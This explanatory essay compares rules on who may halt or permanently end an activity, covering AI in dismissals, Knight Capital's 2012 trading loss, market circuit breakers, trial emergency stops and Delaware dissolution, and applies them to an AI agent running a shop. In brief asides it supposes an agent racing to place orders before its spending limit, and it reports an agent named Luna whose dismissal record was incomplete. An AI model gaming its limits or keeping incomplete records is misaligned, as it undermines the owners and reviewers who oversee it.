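These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, deferred them. They will apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, an agent that recommends dismissals in Europe is subject to the GDPR but not to these oversight duties.

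Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as dismissal, and they may not use it in a way that discriminates on protected grounds. The Illinois rule doesn't require a person to make the decision. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to dismiss someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

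California's privacy regulations contain one of the clearest definitions of a human decision. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgment in dismissals must tell workers they do so and let them either opt out or appeal to a person. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

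A quick click on "approve" is not a human decision by that standard. The people at Andon Labs who reviewed Luna's dismissal of a worker had the authority, but Luna's formal record was incomplete, so whether their review would count depends on what else they examined. A regulator would have the same difficulty with any employer, because it is easier to check what information a reviewer had than what the reviewer considered.

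### Stops that cannot wait for approval

In some failures, it would be a mistake for an agent to ask before shutting down. The trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on the eighth began sending orders without tracking which had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

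Knight's staff were present throughout, but according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the faulty code there too. Internal emails had pointed to an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would not have needed anyone to find the cause. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

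A 2010 rule already required such limits. Brokers had to have controls that automatically rejected orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, and the Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. The case is therefore strong evidence that requiring limits doesn't ensure firms have them in place, though it is of little use for judging what the limits achieve when firms follow the rule.

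American exchanges also halt trading automatically. A fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 share index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next day. The 7 percent halt occurred four times in March 2020, and trading resumed the same day each time.

Automatic halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt in stock trading after a fall of 5 percent and a full-day stop after 7 percent. The two thresholds were so close that traders who feared the second had reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The market reached both on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the system. A shop's limits could have a similar defect. An agent that knows its spending freezes at $5,000 a month may rush to place orders as it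 nears the limit, including some it would otherwise have put off.

Medicine also makes an exception for emergencies. American researchers normally need an ethics board's approval before they change a trial, but they may act first to remove an apparent immediate hazard to patients. A doctor who suspects that a batch of the drug is contaminated can stop giving it at once and report to the board afterwards.

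### Halting by machine, ending by people

These rules suggest that machines may halt an activity but people should decide whether to end it for good. The pattern holds in only some of the fields:

| Field | Who may halt | Who may end permanently |
|---|---|---|
| US stock trading | Software, at preset limits | The exchange, which can remove a company's shares after a chance to appeal |
| Clinical trials | Researchers, at once if there is an immediate hazard | The sponsor, usually after the board's recommendation |
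| Delaware companies | Managers, within the powers the board gives them | The board and the stockholders |
| EU platform work | A human being | A human being |

Platform work is the clearest exception, because the directive reserves even a suspension to a person. A platform can undo a suspension with one command, but a driver who can't work for two weeks may miss the rent. A trading halt also harms people who did nothing wrong, but the harm is spread over the whole market and the halt usually ends within minutes. Whether a halt is safe to automate therefore depends on how reversible it is for the people it affects, as well as for whoever orders it. An agent could reasonably freeze its own advertising budget without asking, but a person should decide whether to cancel all of a worker's shifts, even temporarily.

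People can also decide on a permanent ending years in advance, with no new decision needed when the date comes. A Delaware company may put an end date in its founding document, and under the Delaware Code it then dissolves on that date without a vote, even if nobody files the certificate. An owner could likewise tell an agent to close a shop on a set date unless the owner postpones it, although the evidence may have changed by then.

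A company can also lose its charter through neglect. Delaware voids the charter of a company that leaves its franchise tax unpaid for a year. An agent that failed to pay the tax could end the company's good legal standing without the votes that deliberate dissolution requires. The loss is usually repairable, because the board can revive the charter by filing a certificate and paying what the Delaware Code requires.

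Creditors can also act without the owners' agreement. If a company has pledged all its equipment to a lender and defaults, the lender may be able to sell the equipment without a stockholder vote. Stockbrokers let software sell a customer's shares when the account no longer covers its loan, often without waiting for the customer to reply. The sale may lock in a permanent loss, but the customer agreed to this arrangement when opening the account. Prior consent can therefore replace approval at the time, at least where delay would put someone else's money at risk.

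The rules also differ in what happens after a halt if nobody responds. An exchange reopens by default, because the pause is meant to give traders time to think. A trading firm with a fault like Knight's should stay stopped until someone has found the cause, since the same orders would otherwise start again. An owner has to choose between these defaults for each halt the agent can trigger. If software stops a shop's payments because one order looks wrong, the disputed order should stay blocked until a person has checked it, but rent and wages should still go out on time. Otherwise the shop could lose its lease because of a halt meant to be temporary, before the owner reads the message.
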